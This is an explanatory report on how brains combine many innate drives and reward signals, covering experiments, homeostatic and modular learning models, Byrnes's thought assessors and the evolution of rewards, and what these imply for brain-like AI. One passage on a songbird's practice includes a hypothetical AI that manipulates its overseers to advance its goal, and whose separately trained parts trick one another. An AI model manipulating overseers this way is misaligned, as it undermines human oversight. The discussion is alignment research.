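# Many innate drives or one reward: how brains steer learning, and what it means for the motivations of brain-like AI

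## What it means for a brain to have one reward or many

Psychologists and computer scientists both study reinforcement learning, which is learning from reward and punishment. In the computer scientists' textbook version, the learner receives a single number at each moment, the reward, and learns to collect as much of it as possible over time. Animals do not obviously work this way. A newborn rat already likes sweet tastes and dislikes pain. It also cares about warmth, company and novelty, because its genes build circuits that make it do so. Any hardwired signal that trains or biases learning is a steering signal, and reward is one kind. How brains combine their steering signals is now a question for AI safety as well as neuroscience, because some researchers expect engineers to build AI that learns roughly as brains do.

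A mouse that has had no food or water since yesterday smells a cat. Food, water and its burrow lie in different directions. Hunger, thirst and fear each favour a different action, but the mouse can take only one at a time.

Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, kept mice short of both food and water, held each mouse's head still in front of two spouts, and let it choose on every trial between water and salted liquid food. The mice stayed with one spout for a long run of trials and then switched suddenly. They did not satisfy one need completely before turning to the other, alternate regularly by serving whichever need was larger, or pick at random. When the two needs were about equal, a mouse repeated its last choice more than nine times in ten. The mice also did not get stuck between food and drink, as Aristotle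 had wondered whether an equally hungry and thirsty person would. Later philosophers described the same predicament using a donkey, known as Buridan's ass.

Food also competes with company. In *Need-based prioritization of behavior*, mice turned away from other mice and towards food as they grew hungrier, and well-fed mice did the same when experimenters switched on their hunger neurons.

Cases like these raise two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the brain learns from many steering signals or from one overall measure of success. The second is whether learning from many signals would give an animal, or an AI, many separate motivations. Showing that the brain learns from many signals would not settle the second question.

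### Reward, value and motivation

An innate drive is a circuit, specified by the genes, that makes some things, such as eating when hungry, rewarding or aversive without any learning. The reward function is the rule that turns events, and perhaps thoughts, into reward. A learned motivation is a want that comes from experience, such as wanting to get out of debt. A person acquires that want by dealing with bills and lenders. It grows out of innate drives but is not identical to any of them.

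The value function is the learned estimate of how much reward a situation or plan will lead to, with later rewards counting less than immediate ones. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, a meal worth 5 that is two steps away adds 0.9 × 0.9 × 5, or about 4, to the value of the current location.

Learners improve these estimates using the reward prediction error, the reward received minus the reward predicted. An animal that expects a drink worth 4 and gets one worth 7 has an error of 7 − 4 = +3, so it raises its estimate. If it had expected 7, the error would be zero and it would learn nothing. According to *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates*, a cue that comes just before a reward is not enough for learning; the reward must also be unexpected. The activity of some neurons that release the chemical dopamine closely tracks this error. According to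 *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, they fire more when a reward exceeds the prediction, do not respond when it matches, and fire less when it falls short.

A utility function is a single ranking of outcomes that all of an agent's choices serve, and it includes how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another. Some neuroscientists use "economic utility" as another name for reward, but this report uses the terms separately. Reward trains an agent, while a utility function, if the agent has one, describes what its choices as a whole pursue after training. An agent can have a reward function without having a utility function.

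### Three ways to combine food and water

Suppose an animal is three portions short of food and four short of water, and can choose one portion of either. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) defines reward as the drop in the body's distance from its set points, the levels it needs to maintain. With a simple choice of exponents, that distance is the sum of the squared shortfalls, here 3² + 4² = 25. Eating reduces it to 2² + 4² = 20, a reward of 5. Drinking reduces it to 3² + 3² = 18, a reward of 7.

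If one learner receives those totals, it learns from a summed reward. After enough visits, it values the left path at 5 and the right path at 7, so the animal goes right. If the animal then finds a puddle elsewhere and drinks until it is only one portion short of water, the next drink at the fork is worth just 1, while the food is still worth 5. The stored value for the right path is still 7, so the animal goes right, gets 1, and has an error of −6. If it corrects half of each error, the value drops to 4 and it turns left on the next visit. Keramati and Gutkin reduce this problem by including the body's state in the situation the learner recognises, so the fork has different values when the animal is thirsty and when it is sated. Their learner still needs experience of both states.

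Cold, pain, loneliness and curiosity could all be added to the sum, and the output would still be one number, so a learner with a hundred innate drives added together has one reward function. This is true even if one drive changes the reward for satisfying another, as when thirst reduces the reward for eating. If the exponents are 4 and 2 (fourth powers of the shortfalls, then a square root), a portion of food is worth 5 to an animal that is three portions short of food and lacks nothing else, but only about 1.9 to one that is also four portions short of water.

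Keramati and Gutkin also prove that, if the animal counts later rewards for less, the behaviour that collects the most total reward is also the behaviour that keeps the body closest to its set points over time. Without this discounting, an animal that let its distance from its set points climb from 0 to 25 and then brought it back would lose 25 and regain 25, scoring the same as if it had never gone hungry. With discounting, many needs become one objective, so having many drives does not by itself mean that an animal pursues separate objectives.

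Another possibility is to give each need its own learner. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, built simulated agents this way, with four resources and four learners, each rewarded only for its own resource. At the fork, the food learner's estimates are 5 for left and 0 for right, and the water learner's are 0 and 7. A simple decision process adds the estimates for each action, giving 5 for left and 7 for right, so the animal goes right, as it did with the summed reward. But hunger and thirst are now combined when the animal chooses an action, after each learner has done its learning.

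That can lead the animal to choose badly. Suppose it must first choose between a melon and a path that leads to the fork. The melon is worth 4 as food and 4 as water, 8 in all, while the fork offers either 5 in food or 7 in water. Ignoring discounting, a single learner rates the path at 7 and takes the melon. Separate learners of the standard kind each rate the path by the best outcome for their own need, 5 for food and 7 for water. These add up to 12, so the animal takes the path and gets only 7. It has ranked the path above the melon and the melon above everything the path leads to, which no utility function over these outcomes could produce. The problem can be fixed if each learner learns from what the whole animal actually does next. Since the animal chooses water at the fork, the food learner would then rate the path at 0, and the total would be 7.

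In the remaining arrangement the brain keeps current need out of what it stores. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, model an animal that learns a separate value for each type of reward, from a separate prediction error, and multiplies those values by its present needs only when it chooses:

value = (hunger weight × food value) + (thirst weight × water value)

At the fork, the stored values are one portion of food on the left and one portion of water on the right. With a weight of 5 for food and 7 for water, the animal goes right. After it drinks at the puddle, the weight for water falls to 1, and the animal turns left immediately, without having to learn from a disappointing drink first. Dopamine neurons in mice seem to follow need in a similar way. *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* reports that when mice have learned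 one tone for food and another for water, hunger selectively gates the neurons' response to the tones.

If the weights never change, this model computes exactly the same values as a model with a single summed reward. Millidge and colleagues prove this with a few lines of algebra and illustrate it on a six-by-six grid with three kinds of reward. So an agent with separate reward signals and separate stored values can still behave as if it were pursuing one reward.

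An animal that weights rewards by present need can fail to prepare for future needs. If it has just drunk, it gives water almost no weight, even when it is about to cross a desert. A learner with a summed reward that also registers the state of its body can learn to prepare. Animals that receive alcohol after the same cue every day learn to raise their body temperature when the cue appears, before the alcohol lowers it, and Keramati and Gutkin's simulated learner acquired the same habit.

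Dopamine recordings do not yet show which of these arrangements the brain uses. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 neurons from one monkey and found that 7 responded differently to signals for juice and signals for banana, more neurons than chance would produce. Most of the 19 carried some mixture of the two. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* reports the same prediction-error computation in three parts of the striatum, a deep brain region central to learning values. *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* (Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues, 2026) found that dopamine mostly tracked prediction error in the striatum but leaned towards stimulus intensity in the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala. Separate learners would need several loops that each compute a prediction error, but such loops could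 also all use one shared reward total.

### Many signals, many motivations, inconsistent choices

Whether the brain sums rewards or reweights values, each option ends up with one score, and the animal chooses the option with the highest score. Its preferences change through the day without being inconsistent, because water when thirsty and water when sated are different outcomes, and a single utility function can rank both.

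Conversely, one reward can train several motivations. Suppose the single learner with its summed reward faces the same choice between food and water in two places. In the woods it always arrives three portions short of food and one short of water, so it learns that food is worth 5 there and water 1. By the river it always arrives one portion short of food and four short of water, so it learns that food is worth 1 and water 7. If it recognises places but ignores its own bodily state, it will eat when it arrives very thirsty in the woods and drink when it arrives equally thirsty by the river. Its choices are opposite even though its bodily state and options are the same and it was trained on a single reward function. These are context-bound motivations, which shape choices only in situations like those in which the learner acquired them. The split depends on patchy experience, since enough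 thirsty visits to the woods would erase it. Shard theory, a view of how motivations form, starts from this kind of learning, while coherence arguments hold that agents come under pressure to resolve such conflicts.

An experiment on fish gives partial evidence for context-bound motivation in real animals. Millidge and colleagues report that fish that first met a stimulus when hungry later showed a substantially stronger preference for it over an equally palatable alternative than fish that first met it when sated. They explain the result by multiplying the prediction error by current need. If the error is 1 and the learner corrects half of it, scaled by need, then after one meal a hungry fish with a need weight of 1 stores a value of 0.5, and a nearly full fish with a weight of 0.2 stores 0.1. When the two are later equally hungry, the first fish still values the food five times as much.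 Under this rule, the gap should close with more meals. Because the preference outlasted the hunger in which it formed, the experiment shows that the circumstances of learning affect what an animal later wants, but not that the want switches on and off with those circumstances.

Erratic behaviour does not prove that an animal has several motivations either. The mice at the two spouts switched abruptly and unpredictably, and Richman and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a model of one brain-wide state that drifts, with some noise, across a landscape that the animal's needs reshape, although someone watching the mice might well have guessed that two motivations were competing.

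### Brain-like AI and today's language models

Brain-like AI is hypothetical AI that learns and plans by principles like the brain's. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), argues that such an AI's source code would have a slot where programmers could put any reward function they wanted. The slot would play the role he assigns in people to the hypothalamus and brainstem, which steer the parts of the brain that learn. An earlier post, *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, likens the design to a known family of algorithms in which one part proposes actions, another estimates their value and a model of the world predicts their consequences. The value estimate would have many dimensions, which makes the design closer to Millidge and colleagues' separate values than to a single stored total.

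Today's language models, by contrast, first learn to predict enormous amounts of text that people wrote, and Byrnes holds that their abilities come overwhelmingly from this imitation. That overstates the difference somewhat, since developers now also train these models with a great deal of reinforcement learning. Still, that training starts from a system that has already absorbed human habits of speech and reasoning. A brain-like AI would not start with those habits, and its wants would trace back to whatever reward code its programmers wrote. Byrnes expects the wrong code to produce an AI that is indifferent to whether people live or die, and he says nobody yet knows what the right code would be.

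## The theory that the brain is a learner trained by hardwired signals

Byrnes's slot for reward code comes from a theory of the brain, part of which is older than his version. In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) suggested that the brain learns much as artificial neural networks do, by adjusting its connections to lower a cost function, which measures how badly a network is doing its job. Engineers usually give a network one simple cost function, such as its error in predicting the next word. Marblestone and his colleagues proposed that evolution gave the brain many cost functions, which differ between brain areas and change as a child grows.

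Cost functions are a broader category than rewards. Suppose a baby reaches for a toy and her hand lands three centimetres too far to the left. A reward signal would indicate only that the attempt went badly, so she would have to try other movements to find a better one. An error signal could indicate the direction and size of the miss. Both are steering signals if hardwired circuits produce them, so a brain could have hundreds of steering signals and only a few rewards.

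Marblestone and colleagues expect the brain to have many cost functions because a learner that only looks for patterns will find the strongest ones, which may not be the ones that matter to the animal. Hands matter a great deal to a baby, but they are a weak pattern in what she sees. A computer model by Ullman and colleagues therefore has a crude built-in rule that something that sets another object moving is probably a hand. The rule picks out likely examples, and a network learns from them what hands look like. The network becomes better than the rule because it also learns other cues, such as the attached arm, which let it recognise hands that are not moving. Faces tend to point towards hands, so the model can then use hands to learn where people are looking.

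Specifying a cost function may also take less genetic information than specifying the finished skill. Marblestone and colleagues cautioned that it was far from established which brain processes come from optimising cost functions. In a 2025 essay in Asterisk magazine, Marblestone argued that AI researchers had largely mastered network designs and learning rules but had neglected training signals. By then he had taken up Byrnes's theory of where the brain's training signals come from.

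### Two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain according to which parts are useful before they have learned anything. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised in January 2026), he defines a part as learning from scratch if its early output helps the animal no more often than chance and becomes useful only through learning. He says the cortex, striatum and cerebellum learn from scratch, defining them broadly enough to include the hippocampus and amygdala. These parts, which he calls the learning subsystem, make up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. The hypothalamus and brainstem, which he calls the steering subsystem, are already useful at birth.

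Genes set the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and the speed of learning in each area, even for the parts of the brain that learn from scratch. The steering subsystem can also change. For example, one circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive after it has won a series of fights. Byrnes compares this kind of change to a counter in a computer program, which has one fixed purpose and could not be used to learn anything else.

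Some of his evidence comes from newborns. He cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face and limbs at birth, and that researchers often credit it with things the brainstem does. He also points to the cerebellum, where some 50 billion tiny neurons called granule cells mix incoming signals in many combinations. A human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, which is hardly enough to specify all their connections. If the mixing is random in its details, the neurons that receive the mixtures can use them only by learning. But only some areas of the cortex have granule cells that do this, so the argument does not cover the whole cortex.

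Byrnes's main reason for believing in learning from scratch is that he has assumed it for years and keeps finding satisfying explanations of brain and behaviour. This is weak support, since he both chooses the puzzles and judges the answers.

Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably reject the hypothesis, because they hold that the mind contains innate modules that evolution shaped for particular tasks. Other researchers compare the cortex to a network that evolution has already trained. Byrnes agrees that people have instincts, but he thinks the brainstem and hypothalamus produce them. It is hard to settle this with experiments on infants, because a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn, and some learning may happen in the womb. Researchers even dispute whether newborns copy an adult who sticks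 out their tongue, because newborns also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. If the evolutionary psychologists are right, hardwired circuits might be able to refer directly to concepts built into the cortex, which would make some of the mechanisms in Byrnes's theory unnecessary.

The division also resembles the triune brain, a theory that Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularised in the 1960s and 1970s. They described a reptilian brain with a newer limbic system on top and a still newer neocortex on top of that. Neuroscientists have discarded this theory, partly because the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three layers. Byrnes admits the resemblance but thinks both of his subsystems are at least half a billion years old and have grown more complex together.

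He also argues that compassion and a sense of justice depend on the steering subsystem as much as hunger does, and so rejects the popular idea that the older parts of the brain produce urges and the newer parts produce ideals. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* adds the argument that MuZero, a game-playing program that learns from reward, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero, and would never start fighting for justice. This shows that a learner of this kind needs some reward, but not that all reward in people originates in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

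### Why hardwired circuits need their own senses

A dark shape that expands in the upper part of a mouse's view is often a bird diving at the mouse. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects the shape and connects directly to a circuit for running away. They also have a visual cortex, which can presumably learn to recognise birds far more accurately. The neuroscientist David Linden has cited duplicate sensory systems like these as an example of clumsy design by evolution.

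Byrnes thinks the duplication is necessary. If the visual cortex learns from scratch, the neurons that represent an expanding dark shape will differ from one mouse to the next, and some mice may have no such neurons. Genes therefore cannot specify in advance which neurons to connect to the escape circuit, so the steering subsystem needs simple senses of its own. For vision it has the superior colliculus, a brainstem structure that responds to motion, faces and threats. Taste likewise has both a hardwired processing centre in the brainstem and a learning area in the cortex.

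These simple senses are of little use for most of what people care about. Marblestone's example is a scientist who makes a mistake in front of a colleague she admires and feels ashamed. Shame is an innate reaction, but here it depends on knowing what a scientist is, who this colleague is and what counts as a mistake. That knowledge is in the learning subsystem, in neurons that the genes could not have identified in advance. The brain faces a version of what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem, the difficulty of connecting symbols to the things they stand for. In Byrnes's theory, the brain solves its version with learned circuits that he calls thought assessors.

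### How a thought assessor learns

Each thought assessor learns to predict one of the steering subsystem's signals from whatever the cortex is currently representing, which Byrnes calls a thought whether it is a sight, a memory or a plan. He places the assessors mainly in the striatum and nearby regions, including part of the amygdala.

Laughter is one of Byrnes's best-developed examples. Many biologists think it evolved as a signal of play. Byrnes proposes that a hardwired circuit in the hypothalamus triggers laughter when there are mild signs of danger but the animal is safe. Suppose a father wiggles his fingers above his baby daughter and then tickles her. Her cortex represents the father, his grin and the approaching fingers. This activity reaches her laughter assessor, which has learned nothing yet and predicts a laughter signal of 0. A moment later he touches her ribs. Her steering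 subsystem detects something like an attack with no real threat and produces a laughter signal of 1.

The difference, 1 − 0 = 1, is the assessor's error, and it strengthens the connections from the neurons that were active just beforehand. If the assessor corrects half of each error, it predicts 0.5 the next time and 0.75 the time after that. Later the baby does not laugh when a doctor presses on her belly, which weakens the connections from neurons that represent fingers in general. After many such episodes, the assessor relies on the inputs that predict laughter and largely ignores the rest.

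When the steering subsystem has no strong evidence of its own, it outputs the assessor's prediction, so she starts laughing when her father raises his hands. Byrnes calls this deferring to the predictor. When the steering subsystem does have its own evidence, it overrides the prediction, and the override supplies the error that trains the assessor. Later predictions also train earlier ones. If the father hums before he raises his hands, the strong prediction when the hands appear becomes the target for the weaker prediction during the humming. This is a form of temporal difference learning, a standard AI method that adjusts each prediction toward the next one.

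As the girl grows up, her cortex learns to represent confusion, awkwardness and mild social threat, which can all become inputs to the same assessor. She can then laugh at a joke without being touched. Marblestone reports that researchers have found laughter circuits in tickled rats. This supports the hardwired part of the explanation, but not the assessor that is supposed to connect jokes to those circuits.

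Thought assessors also explain how an innate reaction can spread to situations the person has never experienced. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Marblestone why someone who has only ever flinched at the sight of spiders would react to being told that a spider is on their back. Marblestone answered that the flinch assessor takes its inputs from learned concepts. Neurons that represent spiders are active both when a person sees one and when they hear the word, so connections that formed when the person saw spiders also work when they hear about one. The superior colliculus could not do this, because it responds only to things like small dark objects that move quickly.

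The steering subsystem can override a prediction without any new outside event. In *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, Byrnes retells a story by the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a schoolboy. His drama teacher had him stand at the top of a twelve-foot ladder until the fear went away. After about fifteen minutes of terror, it suddenly did, and it never came back. Byrnes thinks the assessors kept predicting fear until a brainstem circuit shut the reaction off because nothing was happening, and that the resulting large error retrained them. He admits that this can feel like speculation on top of speculation.

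The same could be said of much of the theory. Marblestone calls it "far from validated in its details" and told Patel it was hard to say what the next experiment should be. He thinks proper tests would require large brain-mapping projects and several years. Byrnes has also changed his mind about the anatomy. He keeps his 2021 post *Big picture of phasic dopamine* online as a historical record, with a note that later posts explain most of it better, and says his changes mostly concern how the brain implements the theory. Revising an idea this way is reasonable, but anatomical findings can't easily refute a theory that keeps its main claims when its anatomy changes.

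### Many predictions and one score

Byrnes estimates that people have hundreds or thousands of thought assessors. One might predict goosebumps, another crying, and another the taste of salt. His estimate is a conjecture, not based on a count of circuits, but fruit flies have roughly twenty kinds of dopamine neurons, which suggests that even small brains use many training signals.

One of them predicts valence, the overall good-or-bad score of the current thought. The steering subsystem receives all the predictions, combines them with its own information about things like pain and hunger, and produces the actual valence. If the valence is high, the thought persists and can control movement. If it is low, the cortex drops the thought and produces another.

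Suppose someone is walking to the gym and thinks of going to a café instead. The eating assessor predicts food. If the person is hungry, the steering subsystem gives the café plan a high valence and they turn round. If they have just had lunch, the same prediction leads to a lower valence and they think of the gym again. This resembles the model by Millidge and colleagues in which the brain multiplies stored values by current needs, but Byrnes does not require such simple arithmetic. He also thinks people compare plans by considering them one at a time, because each plan occupies much of the cortex. This fits recordings from the hippocampus of rats at a fork in a maze, which show the animals representing each route in turn.

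In this theory, the brain makes many predictions but uses a single score to decide what to do. Byrnes argues that an animal has to trade warmth against food and safety, and that the only practical way to do this with any foresight is to put everything on a single scale. Most of the assessors other than the one for valence do not carry rewards. Predicting goosebumps or the release of digestive enzymes may help the body prepare, but does not by itself make anything worth pursuing.

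In 2021 a reader asked Byrnes whether different parts of a person's social life might each have their own reward signal. He replied that his working theory used a set of hardwired rules instead of several reward signals. The rules take a person's own state and the state they imagine another person to be in, and produce a reward and a new state. He said he had not worked this out in detail. On this theory, guilt, pride and sympathy could come from many different rules that all contribute to one reward signal.

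Valence also differs from the reward in computer science textbooks. When someone who feels cold walks upstairs to fetch a sweater, the thought of the sweater has positive valence before anything pleasant happens, because the assessor predicts that wearing it will feel good. Here valence behaves like a value. Once the sweater is on, hardwired circuits respond to the warmth and set the valence themselves, as a reward function would. Because the idea of getting the sweater stays in mind the whole way up, the assessor can connect that idea to the warmth in a single learning step. If each step instead reached back only a third of a second, learning to plan a holiday a month ahead would take about ten million steps.

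Byrnes also doubts that the brain adds up rewards over time as textbook learners do. In the 2024 version of his theory, he writes that a stubbed toe that hurts for forty seconds does not seem twice as bad as one that hurts for twenty, and that five minutes later he would not remember how long it had hurt. He suggests that the value assessor mostly predicts the next definite outcome, whenever it comes, rather than the total of all later ones. If so, Keramati and Gutkin's proof that an animal maximising its total discounted reward keeps its body close to its set points may apply only loosely to brains.

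### The bird that has to practise

Some problems are hard to solve with one reward, even one that combines many drives. Byrnes's example in *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021) is a young songbird that has to learn to sing. Suppose a circuit in its brain scores each attempt from 0 to 10, the bird currently scores 2, and an hour of foraging gives a reward of 4.

If the reward for singing is the score, practice earns 2 and foraging earns 4, so the bird goes foraging and never improves. The worse it sings, the less it practises, when it needs to practise more. If the reward is instead 10 minus the score, practice earns 8, so the bird practises. But a note that scores 2 now earns more than a note that scores 3, so the bird learns to sing worse.

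Byrnes rejects some other fixes. The bird could get a reward for improvement, but if an hour of practice raises its score only from 2 to 2.1, the reward is 0.1 and foraging is again more rewarding. It could get a reward for wanting to sing well, but a bird may be unable to think such a thought, and its genes could not identify the neurons that represent it. The brain could make memories of practice more pleasant afterwards, but Byrnes doubts that any mechanism could do this without side effects.

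His solution is to send different signals to different brain areas. The area that chooses notes receives the score, so a 3 beats a 2 and the singing improves. The area that chooses between activities receives 10 minus the score, so when the score is 2, practice is worth 8 and beats foraging. Practice becomes less rewarding as the bird improves, and once its score passes 6, it would rather look for food.

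These two signals cannot be added together the way hunger and thirst can, because they train different choices. Their sum is 10 however the bird sings, so a learner that received only the total would get no information about its song.

Byrnes cites a 2011 paper by Fee and Goldberg for his claim that evolution found this solution. Marblestone describes recordings in which dopamine neurons respond to whether a note moves closer to or further from the song of the bird's tutor. When a male sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, so his learned song does not change. The recordings support the signal for choosing notes, but they do not show what makes a poor singer keep practising. Byrnes's simplified bird has a hardwired standard for a good song, whereas a real bird compares its notes with a memory of its tutor, so its reward depends on something it has learned.

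A bird with enough foresight might manage with one reward. If it expected to score 9 for the rest of its life, a few months at 2 would be worthwhile, and its value function could reflect that. But a young bird has never sung well, so it can't have learned that estimate from experience. The second signal makes up for the missing experience, and an AI with good general knowledge might not need such a signal.

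Byrnes still drew a lesson for AI from the example. If an AI's job is to invent a better solar panel and report on its progress, one reward might train both its plans and its words. If it then comes to want the solar panel too much, it may choose words that manipulate its overseers into helping the project. Byrnes preferred to train the part that chooses words with a separate signal that rewards only clear and honest communication. He had no specific design for this, and he warned that parts of an AI trained on different signals might start trying to trick one another.

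### Why reward should not train perception

In the same essay, Byrnes argues that some parts of the brain should not learn from the main reward. He imagines giving a man named Ned a new learning rule that, after anything very bad happens, adjusts every connection in his brain to make that event less likely to happen again in similar situations. One night, while Ned is camping in the outback, a scuttling noise wakes him, and he opens his eyes to see a huge spider coming straight at him.

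Some of the resulting changes are useful, such as making Ned less keen to camp there again. But the fright also depended on his opening his eyes, so the rule makes him less likely to open them when he hears scuttling. It depended on his visual system classifying a moving black shape as a spider, so the rule makes his visual system less likely to do that too. He would feel better but be in more danger, a problem Byrnes calls wishful thinking.

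More experience would not reliably fix the problem. If reward depends partly on what Ned perceives, he avoids a fright every time he fails to recognise a spider, but is harmed only when one bites him. Byrnes argues that perception should instead learn mainly by predicting the next sensory input. A visual system that failed to recognise spiders would predict their movements badly, and it would learn from those errors whether or not Ned liked the result.

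For the same reason, he thinks, the parts of the brain that compute reward should not learn from it. If the hypothalamus adjusted itself to maximise its own output, it could simply send a high reward all the time. The amygdala and other areas that help calculate reward appear to have separate training signals, and some higher visual areas seem to be rewarded for noticing important things, whether good or bad. Because this signal also rewards noticing threats, it does not encourage Ned to overlook the spider.

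Byrnes wrote in 2021 that low-level sensory processing seems to involve no reward learning. That claim is probably too strong. Marblestone and colleagues had already pointed to studies that found reward signals in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process sight. They also cited evidence that the visual cortex learns to recognise objects without reward, and suggested that reward might only refine this ability. Reward could help an animal learn to tell ripe fruit from unripe without making unripe fruit look ripe. Wishful thinking becomes a danger when the reward depends on whether the animal believes the fruit is ripe.

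## Evolutionary arguments for many signals instead of one measure of fitness

If hardwired circuits produce the brain's rewards, natural selection determined what those circuits reward. They cannot reward fitness itself, because a brain can compute a reward only from something it can detect, and no sense organ detects fitness. Fitness is roughly the number of descendants an animal leaves compared with others of its species. The tongue responds to sugar and the skin to warmth, but nothing in the body registers a one per cent better chance of having grandchildren, who may not be born until the animal is dead.

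The arrival of offspring is easier to detect, but it comes too late and too rarely to teach an animal much. Suppose a young bird has to find food, hide from hawks, win a territory, attract a mate, build a nest and feed its young, and its only reward is 1 when a chick leaves the nest, once a year. It uses temporal difference learning, moving each step's estimate halfway towards the next one's. After the first year only the last step has any value, 0.5. After the second year nest-building reaches 0.25. The estimate for finding food stays at zero until the sixth year, when it rises to about 0.016, and most small songbirds are dead by then. If each step has its own reward of 1, all six estimates reach 0.5 in the first year. The bird can learn about food even sooner, since three sweet berries raise its estimate for berries to 0.875.

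A cleverer learner could connect all its earlier actions to the chick, but it would have to work out which of those thousands of actions had helped. Suppose a diet of red berries adds half a chick to the average brood, while luck makes broods vary with a standard deviation of two chicks. The bird would need about 128 broods on red berries and 128 on blue ones to distinguish the effect from luck by two standard errors. It also could not learn to avoid a berry that killed it the first time.

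### The best reward for a limited learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a definition. It needs a learner, a set of candidate reward functions, a range of environments the learner might be born into, and a measure of fitness. A learner with reward function r lives out a history h, which is everything that happens to it, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. The optimal reward function is

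r* = the r with the highest average F(h) across the environments

The learner never receives F, the measure of fitness. Evolution searches for a good reward function over many generations, while each animal searches for a good value function during its life. Singh and his colleagues expected the reward to capture whatever stays the same across environments, such as the usefulness of food, and the value function to capture what varies, such as where the food is. Fitness is one of the candidate rewards, so by definition the optimal reward can't do worse than fitness. Experiments are needed to find out whether another reward does better, and why.

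In one of their simulations, an animal lives on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness goes up by one for every time step it is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but the animal cannot eat while it is thirsty, and after a drink it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions on animals that lived for 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but only −0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty, so it punished thirst, as did every other reward function that outperformed the best fitness-based one. An animal with no built-in dislike of thirst could eventually have learned to value water as a route to food, but it would have had to learn this from scratch in every life.

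Curiosity can emerge in the same way. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a bird in a small world with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor, and the bird can see a worm only when it is standing on it. The reward had two parts:

reward = (weight × 1 if the bird has just eaten) + (weight × novelty of the action)

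An action counted as more novel the longer it had been since the bird last took it in that place. Over 10,000 steps, a bird rewarded only for eating ate 1.1 worms on average, while a bird that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward gave eating a weight of 0.147 and novelty a weight of 0.989, and a bird with that reward ate 408.7 worms.

The bird rewarded for eating did so badly because it planned with a faulty model of its world. The model could not represent where the bird had already looked, so it kept predicting worms in places where the bird had found them before, and the bird got stuck. Rewarding novelty pushed the bird on to the next corridor. Drives can therefore make up for a learner's limitations, so they should matter less as those limitations disappear.

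In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this by letting the bird see the worm and varying how many steps ahead it could plan. At intermediate depths, the extra reward for novelty helped, sometimes as much as planning two more steps ahead. A bird that could plan eight steps ahead did as well as possible with a reward only for eating. When the worm was hidden again, a bird that kept track of where it had looked ate about 115 worms per thousand steps, compared with 75 for the bird with the best novelty reward.

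Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who reached a similar conclusion about people. Someone who fully understood cause and effect would do best by wanting only to have as many descendants as possible. Everyone else does better if they also want food and sex. This argument explains why animals have many drives, but gives much less reason to expect a very capable AI to need them.

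In all these simulations the researchers decided what counted as fitness. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) instead let simulated animals be born and die, so that rewards spread only if the animals that had them reproduced. Too much food stopped the rewards from evolving. Scarcer food that occasionally moved around led to smaller rewards for movement, and rewards for less important foods were less stable.

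### Which kind of curiosity works where

Curiosity does not seem to be a by-product of hunger. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to explore it. Children explore soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. Curiosity could reward several different things, and *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) compares six of them in simulated worlds of 100 places connected by corridors. Some worlds had a room that was easy to enter and hard to leave, some had a room with exits to everywhere, and some had a room where moves ended in random places.

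Three of the signals are easy to confuse. Novelty rewards an agent for visiting places it has rarely been, surprise rewards it for outcomes it thought unlikely, and information gain rewards it according to how much an outcome changes its model of the world. In most worlds, agents that sought information gain were best at finding every place and at building an accurate model, while novelty-seekers spread their visits most evenly. But the ranking depended on the layout. Novelty-seekers were among the best at finding every place when the places lay in a line, and among the worst when the paths branched a lot, because they headed for a new place without trying the other exits.

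Agents that sought surprise eventually spent much of their time in the random room, because a random move is always somewhat surprising and so always gives them some reward. Information gain there runs out once an agent has learned the odds.

An equal mixture of novelty and information gain came close to the best result on every measure across 135 further kinds of world. Such mixtures were also good at finding food-like rewards, including ones that appeared late and without warning. This supports the idea that two drives are better than one, but the researchers added the two signals together to make one reward. Unlike real animals, their agents also had perfect memory and planned efficiently.

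### When proxies check each other and when they fail together

Sweetness and novelty are proxies, measurable stand-ins for a goal that can't be measured directly. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* explains that proxies in human institutions are imperfect because information about long-term results isn't available when a decision has to be made. The same reason applies to animals. A bird can't know how many more chicks it will raise by eating a berry, just as a journal can't know whether a study will replicate before accepting it.

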